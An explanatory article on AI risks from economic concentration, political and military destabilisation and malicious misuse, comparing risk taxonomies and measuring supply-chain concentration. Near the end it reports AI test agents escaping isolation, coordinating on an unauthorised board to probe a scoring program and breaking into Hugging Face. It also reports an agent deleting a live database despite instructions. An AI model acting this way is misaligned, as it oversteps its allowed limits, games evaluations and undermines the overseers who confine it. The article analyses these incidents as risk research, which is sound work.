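# Economic concentration, political and military destabilisation, and malicious misuse as risks from advanced AI

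## The three channels and the terms needed to discuss them

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that perform tasks for which people need intelligence, such as writing, planning or finding faults in a program. Much of the writing on its dangers concerns systems that slip out of human control, but advanced AI could also do great harm while doing exactly what its users ask. It could concentrate wealth and market power in a few hands, upset the political and military balances that restrain the powerful, and enable more people to deliberately cause mass harm. Each is a risk channel, meaning a distinct causal route from AI to harm with its own actors, mechanism and remedies.

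Making AI perfectly obedient would solve a serious problem but leave all three channels open, because none of them requires an AI that disobeys. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that a system that follows its instructions faithfully can help a user who already means to do harm. They also observe that power can collect around the people who control a technology even when it works as they intend. In their account, a war could grow out of automated systems, incomplete information and people under pressure to respond, without any machine deciding to start it.

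### Definitions and examples

Economic concentration means that a few firms, people or countries hold a growing share of markets, income or wealth. The typical actor is a company that owns a leading AI system or something scarce needed to build one, such as advanced chips. It need not break the law or intend harm. Concentration hurts workers whose labour no longer gives them bargaining power, customers with no other supplier, and countries that must buy their AI abroad. Suppose one company rents out an AI that does bookkeeping and contract work for a tenth of what staff cost. Within a few years, most firms in the country have let their own staff go and depend on the AI, so they keep paying when the company triples its price.

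Political and military destabilisation has two parts. The political part is AI weakening the checks, dependencies and rules that keep a political system accountable and orderly. For example, a ruler with automated police depends less on officers who might refuse an order. The military part is AI weakening strategic stability, the condition in which rival states have little reason to strike first or to race for arms. The actors are mostly governments and people inside them, such as rulers, security chiefs and military commanders. The victims are citizens who lose their means of removing a ruler and people affected by a war, including those in countries not involved in it. Suppose a state builds an AI that successfully tracks a rival's missile submarines. The rival's generals can no longer count on the submarines to survive a surprise attack, so they order their forces to launch missiles at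 the first radar warning. A false warning that both sides would previously have waited out can then start a war.

Malicious misuse is the use of AI by a person, group or state to cause harm intentionally. The actor may be a fraudster, a terrorist cell or a hostile intelligence service. The actor chooses the victims, but a weapon that spreads by itself can also harm people the actor did not target. Suppose a small sect wants to release a disease in a city but cannot attempt it because it has no biologist. An AI model answers the sect's questions correctly, and after a year the sect is able to attempt the release.

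The sect differs from the company and the generals in its intent, because it wanted people to fall ill, while the company wanted profit and the generals wanted safety. But intent does not settle how to classify every case. A ruler who turns AI on his opponents means to harm them, yet his conduct still belongs under political destabilisation if he destroys the means of holding him to account. Writers also differ over the word "misuse", which some use much more broadly than "malicious misuse". Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* applies it to every existential catastrophe (a loss from which humanity never recovers) that human decisions about AI bring about, so it covers great wars and totalitarian rule.

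### Misalignment and accidents

Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not want. Accident risk is the broader risk of harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended, whether because it learned a wrong goal or merely because it has a fault. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, however, defines misalignment as conflict with human intentions or values, which may be those of the developer, the user or society as a whole. An AI that helps the sect acts in line with its user's intentions but against those of nearly everyone else. Distinguishing the three channels from misalignment therefore requires defining misalignment by the intentions of the people who build and operate the system.

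A rough test that works for most cases is to ask whether the harm would still have happened if the AI had done precisely what the person in charge of it asked. If so, the harm came through one of the three channels; otherwise, it was an accident or a case of misalignment.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes two incidents that illustrate the difference between an accident and malicious misuse. The accident happened in July 2025, when an AI agent (a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) deleted a company's live database on a coding platform, although the user had asked it to pause changes. The misuse involves campaigns, recorded by the US Federal Bureau of Investigation since April 2025, in which attackers use AI-generated voices to pose as senior government officials and try to get access to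 accounts, sensitive information or money. In these campaigns the software works as intended, but the attackers use it to do harm. After the deletion, the coding platform separated its customers' development databases from their live ones, which was a sensible response to the accident but would not prevent voice impersonation.

The test is less reliable when an accident happens in a dangerous setting. Suppose an AI early-warning system raises a false alarm during a nuclear crisis. The alarm is a malfunction, but it becomes a catastrophe only because two governments have left themselves just minutes to react, and perfecting the software would not give them more time. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository*, a database of more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, contains a similar overlap. It has separate entries for weapons and mass harm, the centralisation of power, competitive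 dynamics, and AI that pursues its own goals. Yet the entry on competitive dynamics also covers a cause of accidents, because it describes developers and states that release error-prone systems as they race one another. Analysts who divide the field into misuse, accident and structural harm have the same difficulty with borderline cases.

### Transformative AI, frontier models and open weights

Transformative AI is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) traces this comparison to a definition Holden Karnofsky gave in 2016. It also cites a looser definition from Allan Dafoe, who wrote in 2018 of radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone prefer the term to "human-level AI" because a system could have enormous effects on society without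 human-level thought. For example, the submarine tracker described above could upset a military balance even if it couldn't hold a conversation.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also distinguish claims that people tend to conflate. Nuclear weapons permanently changed war and diplomacy, but only that one domain. Electricity spread through most industries and daily life. The industrial revolution altered the whole course of economic growth and human well-being, a larger change still. On their analysis, all these changes are practically irreversible because no group, however motivated, could undo them with the knowledge and resources available. Someone who calls AI "transformative" may mean any of these kinds of change, so it helps to ask which.

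A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, where "general-purpose" means that the model can do many kinds of task. A model that is at the frontier in January may no longer be there by December, so the World Internet Conference bases its definition on capability and sets no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it.

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output. If the developer publishes them, the model has open weights, and anyone with suitable computers can run and alter it. An open-source model comes with more, such as code and documentation, though people disagree over how much more. A company that keeps the weights private and runs the model on its own machines can refuse requests, record them or close a customer's account. Once the weights are public, the company cannot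 apply these controls to copies that others run, and it cannot recall those copies.

Estimates of what the most advanced AI systems can do in late 2026 depend somewhat on the measure used. METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take a human expert and finds the length at which a model succeeds, usually half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the result at tasks of about one working week, with the length doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Judgment lags behind, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam, in *The Most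 Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that internal data from OpenAI and Google, two of the leading developers, show AI managing far shorter tasks in real work, and that the gap is growing. AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR estimated that the developer Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did up to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), though Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the published version. Bengio and colleagues put the weekly users of leading systems at 700 million or more in February 2026. The World Internet Conference cites a McKinsey survey from the middle of the year in which nearly nine in ten of 1,719 respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. Official EU statistics for 2025 are probably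 a sounder guide, and show more than 40% of enterprises using AI in information and communication and in professional services, the sectors where use would be expected to be highest. The World Internet Conference also describes AI spreading into public services, but gives no comparable percentage for government.

### Hazard, risk and the offence-defence balance

Bengio and colleagues distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", which are nearly synonymous in ordinary speech. They define a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, and risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. For example, publishing a model that can provide extensive information about viruses is a hazard. The risk depends on how likely it is that somebody uses the model to start an epidemic, and how bad the epidemic would be.

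Likelihood and severity can come apart entirely. One common way to combine them is expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the size of the loss. Take a one-in-ten chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people, and a one-in-ten-million chance of an attack that kills a billion. The expected loss is 100 deaths in both cases:

0.1 × 1,000 = 100 and 0.0000001 × 1,000,000,000 = 100.

Few people would treat the two attacks as the same problem. Society recovers from the smaller one and learns from it. The larger one would kill about an eighth of humanity, more than the threshold of roughly 10% of the world's population at which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) begins to call a risk catastrophic. The paper places existential risks, from which humanity never regains its full potential, above catastrophic ones. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that some writers use "risk" for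 expected loss and others for the probability of one particular disaster, so the two numbers are not interchangeable.

Deaths are also a poor measure of some of these harms. A monopoly or dictatorship may kill few people, and its severity depends largely on how long it lasts and whether anyone can undo it. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore count permanent human disempowerment, the lasting loss of people's influence over civilisation's direction, as an extreme outcome in its own right, and note that it need not begin with an acute disaster. Martin scores scenarios separately for likelihood and for the chance that they end in existential catastrophe, and says that the scores rest on intuition.

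The offence-defence balance is how much easier or cheaper it is to attack than to defend in a given field. Bengio and colleagues define a shift towards defenders as one that makes attacks costlier or less consequential, and a shift towards attackers does the opposite. AI can shift the balance either way. For example, a model that finds software flaws helps both the company trying to repair them and the thief trying to exploit them. Defenders gain if the company gets the model first and repairs the flaws quickly. But if thousands of hospitals and waterworks take months to install the repair, the thief can still attack them during that time. The balance may differ for disease, where defenders have to make and distribute a vaccine, and for armies.

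### Why the division matters

Grey and Segerie sort risks by who or what bears the main responsibility, because this shows where somebody could intervene. The three channels fall to quite different institutions. Economic concentration is a matter for competition authorities, tax legislators and company boards, whose tools include merger control, taxes on capital and rules about access to chips and models. They may have no wrongdoer to pursue. Grey and Segerie remark that when harm emerges from the way AI fits into a whole economy, responsibility is spread over so many actors that the usual means of holding someone accountable work badly.

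Responsibility for addressing political destabilisation lies with the lawmakers, judges and officials who decide who may command a state's AI systems and who may overrule those commands. For military destabilisation, it lies with commanders and diplomats. Sienicki and Sienicki want military safeguards that preserve time to verify a warning and deliberate before anyone acts irreversibly.

Developers, laboratory suppliers, the police and public-health services all share responsibility for preventing malicious misuse. A developer has to limit who gets access to a model and what help it gives, as Sienicki and Sienicki argue. Making the model more reliable does not prevent misuse, because a reliable model carries out harmful instructions as reliably as harmless ones.

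Martin similarly considers each actor in turn and suggests international agreements to keep advanced systems from authoritarian governments, regulation for companies that use AI to entrench a monopoly, and strict security against terrorists and hackers, including not releasing models openly. In Martin's judgment, no single strategy covers all of these actors, and some strategies conflict. Surveillance that finds a terrorist cell, for example, would also help a government find its critics.

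## How risk analyses separate misuse, accident and structural harm

In 2019 analysts commonly divided the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division misses harms that occur when the technology works properly and nobody abuses it. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which covers how AI changes people's incentives and the environment in which they compete. A monopoly that grew lawfully, or a nuclear balance that has become unstable, fits poorly under either misuse or accidents.

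### The argument for a structural perspective

Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe misuse as people using AI unethically, most clearly when they have malicious motives. Someone might fake a video to cause political disruption, or turn a self-guiding drone into a flying bomb. People who study misuse therefore focus on who can obtain dangerous capabilities, and have discussed reviewing AI research before publication. A typical accident is a self-driving car misreading its surroundings and crashing. The usual remedies are technical, such as making a system's workings easier to inspect and making it less likely to fail in unfamiliar conditions.

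Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the ideas of misuse and accident are both useful, but that each directs attention to the last step in a causal chain, meaning the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong. Analysts who look only at that step will recommend ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for the guilty. But the chain is often much longer, and a government could intervene at many earlier points.

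Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural harm with the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's railways contributed to it. Railway timetables interlocked, so a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. Governments that mainly wanted to defend themselves, and were unsure what their neighbours would do, had little room to wait. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, yet they may have made the war more likely and larger. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the example illustrates a mechanism without proving that it operated in 1914.

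The test for separating structural harm from misuse and accident is whether the risk would remain if one agent behaved differently. Misuse analysts assume that the harm would become much less likely if a malicious person had less motive or access, and accident analysts assume the same if an engineer were more careful. Structural analysts assume that in many situations the risk would "basically be left unchanged even after a change in one agent's behavior". Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set the snow moving.

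The result of the test can depend on how everyone else responds. Suppose five companies are racing to release a new kind of AI, and each independently has a 10% chance of causing a disaster through haste. The chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

If one company withdraws and nothing else changes, the chance falls to

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%.

But the other four may hurry to win its customers. If that raises each one's chance of a disaster from 10% to about 12.3%, the total risk is back at 41%, as it was before the withdrawal. Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not specify how much a risk must fall before it is no longer "basically" unchanged, so the test works best when rivals would quickly replace whoever withdraws.

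Zwetsloot and Dafoe also distinguish two directions of influence. In one, AI changes the structure. Their first example works like the submarine tracker described earlier, and they add that the resulting war might involve no AI weapons. They leave open how plausible this scenario is. They see similar mechanisms in cyberattacks and in the economy. States may feel they have to penetrate each other's networks before a crisis starts. If AI increases returns to scale, meaning that larger producers gain a growing advantage over smaller ones, markets may become monopolies without anybody breaking a rule.

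Existing structures also shape how people build and use AI. After a fatal crash involving a self-driving Uber car in 2018, investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' vehicles. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressures.

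A country can change such pressures through legislation, regulators and courts. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the international problem is harder because no authority can do the same between countries. They quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if adversaries did so and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed. An agreement to hold back would need a shared definition of the problem, agreed limits, technical means of monitoring them and credible punishment for violations. States have managed this before, for instance in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

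### A perspective or a category

Other writers soon used "structural risk" for somewhat different ideas. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone tried to settle the term's meaning by treating structure as a perspective an analyst can take on any risk, rather than as a list of risks. They define structural causes as incentives that make even competent, well-meaning people more likely to do something harmful.

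On this reading, accidents and misuse can also have structural causes. The Uber crash was partly an accident, but competition helped to cause it. Misuse may have a structural cause when researchers publish a powerful model for prestige and someone else uses it to spread misinformation. Harm can also occur without malice or incompetence. Companies and armies might gradually hand decisions to AI systems because those that refuse would fall behind, until people no longer control the outcome.

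Clarke and Whittlestone separate these "AI risks with structural causes" from "non-AI risks partly caused by AI", in which the immediate cause of harm need not involve AI. For example, AI might speed up biotechnology, and a terrorist might then use the new techniques without AI. The second category also includes the loss of secure nuclear forces, the spread of surveillance and the growth of monopolies, none of which requires malice or incompetence.

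If structure is only a perspective, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of existential risk is structural. Clarke and Whittlestone suggest asking instead how important structural causes are for a particular risk, and how much a change in incentives would reduce it compared with other measures. This approach guides action better but makes the term "structural" less useful for sorting risks. They accept that someone may still define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, as long as the definition is explicit and acknowledges its vague boundary.

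### The dispute over "accident" and "misuse"

The AI safety researcher David Krueger went further in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023; "x-risk" is short for existential risk), asking people to stop using the two older terms as a pair. He argued that both give a false picture of how AI might destroy humanity. "Accident" suggests an unpredictable event, which excuses developers who should have known better, and "misuse" suggests a villain who wants to destroy the world, which almost nobody does. He thought the real problem was that many people will accept some risk to everyone for a large personal benefit. He compared the situation to climate change and judged the large majority of existential risk from AI to be structural. Clarke and Whittlestone discourage this kind of estimate, although Krueger recommended their article as a good introduction.

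Several readers denied that calling a harm an "accident" excuses anyone. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" sounded more like an excuse, because it implies that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers simply need to be more careful, even though their incentives push them to be less careful.

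Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, defended the distinction because newcomers who hear that AI might kill everyone often assume that somebody would have to order it to. He wanted a simple way to separate that scenario from one in which the people who switched the system on never wanted the deaths. Rob Bensinger proposed classifying cases by what developers intended, and counting it as an accident if a would-be dictator's AI escapes his control, since his ambitions no longer determine the result.

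But Byrnes also made a strong case that the two terms don't cover every possibility. Suppose two countries each tell a very powerful AI to win a war, and the fighting wipes out humanity. The systems did what the generals wanted, so this was not an accident in Byrnes's sense, and he did not want to call either side's conduct misuse. He agreed with Krueger that "accident versus misuse" is a poor division for existential risk. Krueger replied that even intention is less clear than it seems in this example, because no designer wanted humanity to die. Much of the argument was about the connotations of a word, but they ended up agreeing that some catastrophes are neither accidents nor misuse.

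In the comments on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, one reader objected to describing the Uber crash as an accident, because the engineers must have realised that disabling the brake would make the car less safe. A co-author replied that harm can come from "malintent, incompetence, or the incentives", and often from a complicated mixture of all three. Analysts could classify each case by what "mostly" caused it, but the co-author thought this generally added confusion because nobody had said what "mostly" means.

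Another comment there offers a finer scale, taken from law. The highest level is intent, where a person seeks the harm. The next is oblique intent, where the harm is a known side effect of something else the person wants. Recklessness follows, where the person knows there is a chance of harm, and then negligence, where the person should have known. A true accident is harm that nobody could have been expected to foresee. On this scale, the Uber engineers were probably reckless, and Krueger's careless AI developers would fall between oblique intent and negligence, depending on what they knew.

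It is still useful to separate misuse from the failures of AI systems because a remedy for one can make the other worse, and calling every disaster "structural" would obscure this trade-off. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future AI agents with general intelligence. They argue that many current techniques for making AI follow people's goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although in principle some techniques would not.

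### Where later schemes place the same harms

Later writers have mostly kept some version of these distinctions but have drawn the lines in different places. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts risks by cause into four categories: malicious use, which is intentional; an "AI race", a structural cause in which competition pushes countries and companies to use unsafe systems; organisational risks, which cover accidents at developers; and rogue AIs that people cannot control.

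*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), the study behind the MIT database mentioned earlier, uses two classifications because causes and kinds of harm would not fit into one scheme. A cause such as "humans create dangerous AI by mistake" does not correspond to any single kind of harm. The first classification records who or what caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after the system's release. The second sorts harms into seven domains and 24 subdomains, such as privacy and misinformation. In a version with 1,612 risks, the source documents presented 34% as intentional, 35% as unintentional and 31% without a clear statement of intent, so a simple split between misuse and accident would have left nearly a third of the database unsorted. Competitive dynamics accounted for only 1% of entries, but this figure reflects how often the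 source documents listed such risks, not how likely they are.

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviews 86 academic documents and sorts the large-scale harms they describe into 13 categories. It separately lists 50 "sources" of risk, such as terrorist access or races between developers. It records which risks the literature discusses without judging whether they are plausible.

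*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from the AI developer Google DeepMind, sorts risks into four areas according to what would reduce them. Misuse is harm that a user deliberately causes against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. A mistake is harm that the system causes unknowingly, as when an AI running a power grid overloads a line that it did not know needed maintenance. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations or systems, where changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm. Dafoe co-wrote this paper, and its definition of structural risk is close to his earlier test with Zwetsloot, except that it concerns preventing the harm rather than the level of risk.

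Bengio and colleagues divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, uses five headings in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026): the autonomy of AI systems, misuse for destruction, misuse for seizing power, economic disruption, and indirect effects.

The table shows where each scheme places five harms. Italics mark placements inferred from a scheme's definitions because its text does not name the harm or assign it directly.

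| Scheme | Market concentration | Seizure of political power | Nuclear instability | Autonomous weapons | Bioterrorism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use | Malicious use | AI race | AI race | Malicious use |
| Slattery and colleagues | Socioeconomic harms (power centralisation) | *Socioeconomic harms (power centralisation)* | *Socioeconomic harms (competitive dynamics)* | Malicious actors (weapons and mass harm) | Malicious actors (weapons and mass harm) |
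| Uuk and colleagues | Power | Power | Warfare; Security | *Security* | Warfare |
| Shah and colleagues | *Structural risks* | *Misuse, unless the developer is responsible* | *Structural risks* | *Structural risks, if rivalry drives their use* | *Misuse* |
| Bengio and colleagues | No section | No section | No section | No section | Malicious use |
| Amodei | Economic disruption | Misuse for seizing power | Misuse for seizing power | Misuse for seizing power | Misuse for destruction |

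### Why one harm appears under different headings

Bioterrorism falls under misuse or malicious actors in five of the six schemes. Uuk and colleagues put it under warfare, but only because they sort by type of harm. Market concentration, by contrast, is under a different heading in almost every scheme.

Power can become concentrated in several ways. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "bottom-up" misuse by citizens from "top-down" misuse by governments and companies. They fear that a government worried about terrorism might monitor everyone and restrict AI to a trusted few, which could lead to a permanent totalitarian regime. They also expect companies to use powerful AI to manipulate customers and dominate politics. In both scenarios somebody deliberately uses AI to gain or keep power, so "malicious use" is a reasonable heading. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a monopoly that arises from returns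 to scale, without anyone needing to manipulate others. The two accounts are compatible because they describe different routes to concentrated power. But a reader who saw only the heading "malicious use" might look for a wrongdoer even when there isn't one.

A category can also be too broad, covering harms with different causes. *Classifying sources of AI x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, groups stable totalitarianism with a future in which competition slowly erodes human values and leaves people powerless. A reader proposed renaming the group "long-term AI misuse". That name fits totalitarianism reasonably well, but competition can erode values without anyone misusing AI.

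Hendrycks and colleagues put autonomous weapons under "AI race" because they expect rivalry to push armies into using them. Slattery and colleagues list them with other weapons under malicious actors. But Hendrycks and colleagues also say that such weapons could lead to catastrophe through malicious use, accidents, loss of control or a greater likelihood of war, so their heading reflects the route they chose to emphasise.

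The word "systemic" is confusing because risk analyses define it differently. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks from the widespread use of AI, such as effects on employment. Uuk and colleagues follow the European Union's AI Act, which uses it for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. A biological attack is therefore a systemic risk for Uuk and colleagues, but not for Bengio and colleagues.

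What an analysis covers also depends on its purpose. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their plan because these often require new norms or institutions, which a developer can do little to create. They also leave out mistakes, because they expect ordinary safety engineering to make severe ones rare. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition of their report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left broader effects to other bodies, including a United Nations panel. A foreword by India's technology minister mentions the concentration of power, but no section has that title. The empty cells in the table are therefore not a judgment that these harms are unlikely, but a government relying on the 2026 report alone would lack a dedicated assessment of them.

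The most serious gap comes from the definition of misuse. If the head of an AI company used its best model to take over a government, the harm would fit none of Shah and colleagues' four areas. It would not be misuse, because the developer wanted it. It would not be misalignment or a mistake, because the system did what the developer intended. Nor would it be structural, because a change in one person's behaviour would have prevented it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their areas overlap and do not cover everything, but the harm left out here is one of the gravest. Amodei's heading "misuse for seizing power" includes it, and he names AI companies among the actors to worry about.

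### Three working tests

These disagreements suggest three questions to ask about any particular harm, whichever scheme it comes from.

One question is whether anybody who built, ordered or used the AI wanted the harm itself. The legal scale of culpability helps here because it distinguishes harm that someone sought, harm that someone foresaw and accepted, and harm that nobody could have foreseen.

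Another test, the single-agent counterfactual, is whether the risk would have stayed about the same if the actor closest to the harm had behaved differently and everyone else had responded as expected. If so, punishing or replacing that actor will do little good. The analyst has to say who counts as one agent, since a parliament or a dominant company can change far more than an engineer can.

Analysts must also ask whose rules define misuse. A developer may forbid a use that the law allows, or sell a system for a purpose that most people would condemn. Zwetsloot and Dafoe refer to "unethical" use, which requires a moral judgment. Shah and colleagues refer to the developer's intent, which is easier to establish but leaves the developer's own conduct unexamined.

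**Lawful state surveillance.** Suppose a parliament allows the police to scan every private message with AI to find terrorists. The officials want to prevent attacks and accept the loss of privacy as a side effect. Replacing one police chief would change little, because the next would have the same cheap tools and the same fear of missing an attack. Repealing the law would change a great deal, so the result of the counterfactual test depends on whether it is applied to the police chief or the parliament. Nobody has broken the law, but the police may have broken the developer's terms of use, in which case Shah and colleagues would call it misuse. On balance, the harm to privacy is structural. If the police start searching for the government's critics, their intent changes and the case becomes Hendrycks and colleagues' top-down misuse, even though the software and the law are the same.

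Suppose an AI company wins nearly all of a market by offering a better service at a lower price. It wanted profits but did not intend to hurt anyone, and it broke no rule. If it won because of returns to scale, a rival would probably have won in its place, so the harm is structural. If it won by buying its only serious competitor, a competition authority could have kept the market open by blocking that one purchase. The single-agent test therefore gives different results for two monopolies that look identical to their customers, and points to different remedies.

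**An autonomous weapon used as ordered.** Suppose a commander sends a drone to select and kill enemy soldiers without further human approval, and it does. The commander intended the deaths, but that alone does not make the strike misuse, since soldiers in war lawfully intend to kill. Whether it is misuse depends on whose rules apply. The developer and the army approved the strike, but the laws of war might forbid it if, for example, the drone could not tell soldiers from civilians. If the commander had refused, those soldiers might have lived, but both armies would still be under pressure to adopt such weapons, as Bob Work's remark suggests. So a single unlawful strike is misuse, for which a court can hold someone responsible, while the spread of the weapons is a structural problem. Hendrycks and colleagues add that automation could weaken accountability, because commanders could blame violations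 on machine failure.

On 11–13 July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, and its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) later traced the attack to a swarm of them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

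No malicious user ordered the break-in, so it was not malicious misuse, although a list arranged by topic would put it under cyberattacks, next to the work of criminals. OpenAI wanted the agents to attack targets within the test, not another company. Under Shah and colleagues' definitions, the break-in was misalignment if the agents knew they were acting against OpenAI's intent, and a mistake if they did not. On the legal scale, OpenAI's responsibility depends on what its staff knew, or should have known, about the weaknesses in the isolation.

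The single-agent test is easier to apply to this attack than to the wider risk. Effective isolation at OpenAI would probably have prevented the attack. But Anthropic disclosed later that month that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Similar failures at two rival developers are some evidence of a shared cause, which might be competitive pressure or the difficulty of confining capable agents. Better isolation at one company would leave much of the risk in place if the cause is competitive pressure, though a confinement method that worked there could also protect other companies if the cause is technical difficulty.

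## Economic concentration in the AI industry

The remedy for a monopoly depends on how it arose, so it matters whether AI by its nature pushes market power towards a few firms, and at which stage of production. A company that sells a chatbot usually trains it on machines in a cloud provider's data centres. Those machines run on chips that another company designed and a third manufactured, using equipment and refined minerals from other suppliers. Firms near the final customer are "downstream" and their suppliers are "upstream". Each stage is a separate market, and one can have many sellers while the next has only one.

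### Measuring concentration stage by stage

The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares of a market. If four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10%, the index is

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

A market with thousands of tiny firms scores close to 0, and a monopoly scores 10,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a merger always raises the index. If the two smallest firms in the example merge, it rises to 3,400. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, about 3.3 in the example before the merger. US competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, a threshold they lowered from 2,500 in 2023.

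Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied this index to the whole AI supply chain, with figures as they stood in July 2026.

| Stage | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms or countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
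| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1 |

High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, and advanced packaging joins memory and logic into a working unit. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the leading-edge lithography machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. For AI chips, Akimitsu gives only the leading firm's share, about 86%. That share alone would put the Herfindahl-Hirschman index near 7,400, even if all the firm's rivals were tiny.

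This is a preprint by a single author, and the figures behind it vary in quality. Several of the chip figures are analysts' estimates. The model figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. It excludes customers who buy directly from a developer, and people who use such a service can already switch models easily, so the score of 1,150 is probably too low for the market as a whole.

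*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reported that OpenAI had 39% of spending at the end of 2023, Microsoft 30% and Google DeepMind 7%. Those three shares alone produce an index of about 2,470. But Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, and counting the two as one supplier raises the index to at least 4,810. New competition since 2023 may explain part of the gap between this figure and Akimitsu's, but the gap also reflects differences in what is measured and which companies are counted as one firm.

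The result changes again when concentration is measured by country instead of by firm. In Akimitsu's sample for 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models and American ones released 68. The index for that year is about 490 by firm but about 4,000 by country. A customer in Brazil can choose among many developers, but nearly all of them are subject to the Chinese or American government.

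A concentrated market also doesn't necessarily give its leading firm market power, which is the ability to raise prices or lower quality without losing customers. A firm may hold 90% of a market because its product is the best, and lose that share quickly once it charges more. Akimitsu accepts this, but argues that steps such as lithography are so narrow and so hard to replace that a high score there reflects a real bottleneck. This argument is convincing for lithography, which has only one supplier, but less convincing for AI chips. Google already makes its own chips, and AMD and Intel are trying to enter the market, as Goldstein and Salib point out in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026).

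### The natural-monopoly argument and the replies to it

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, and two firms would split that quantity into Q₁ and Q₂, then

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂).

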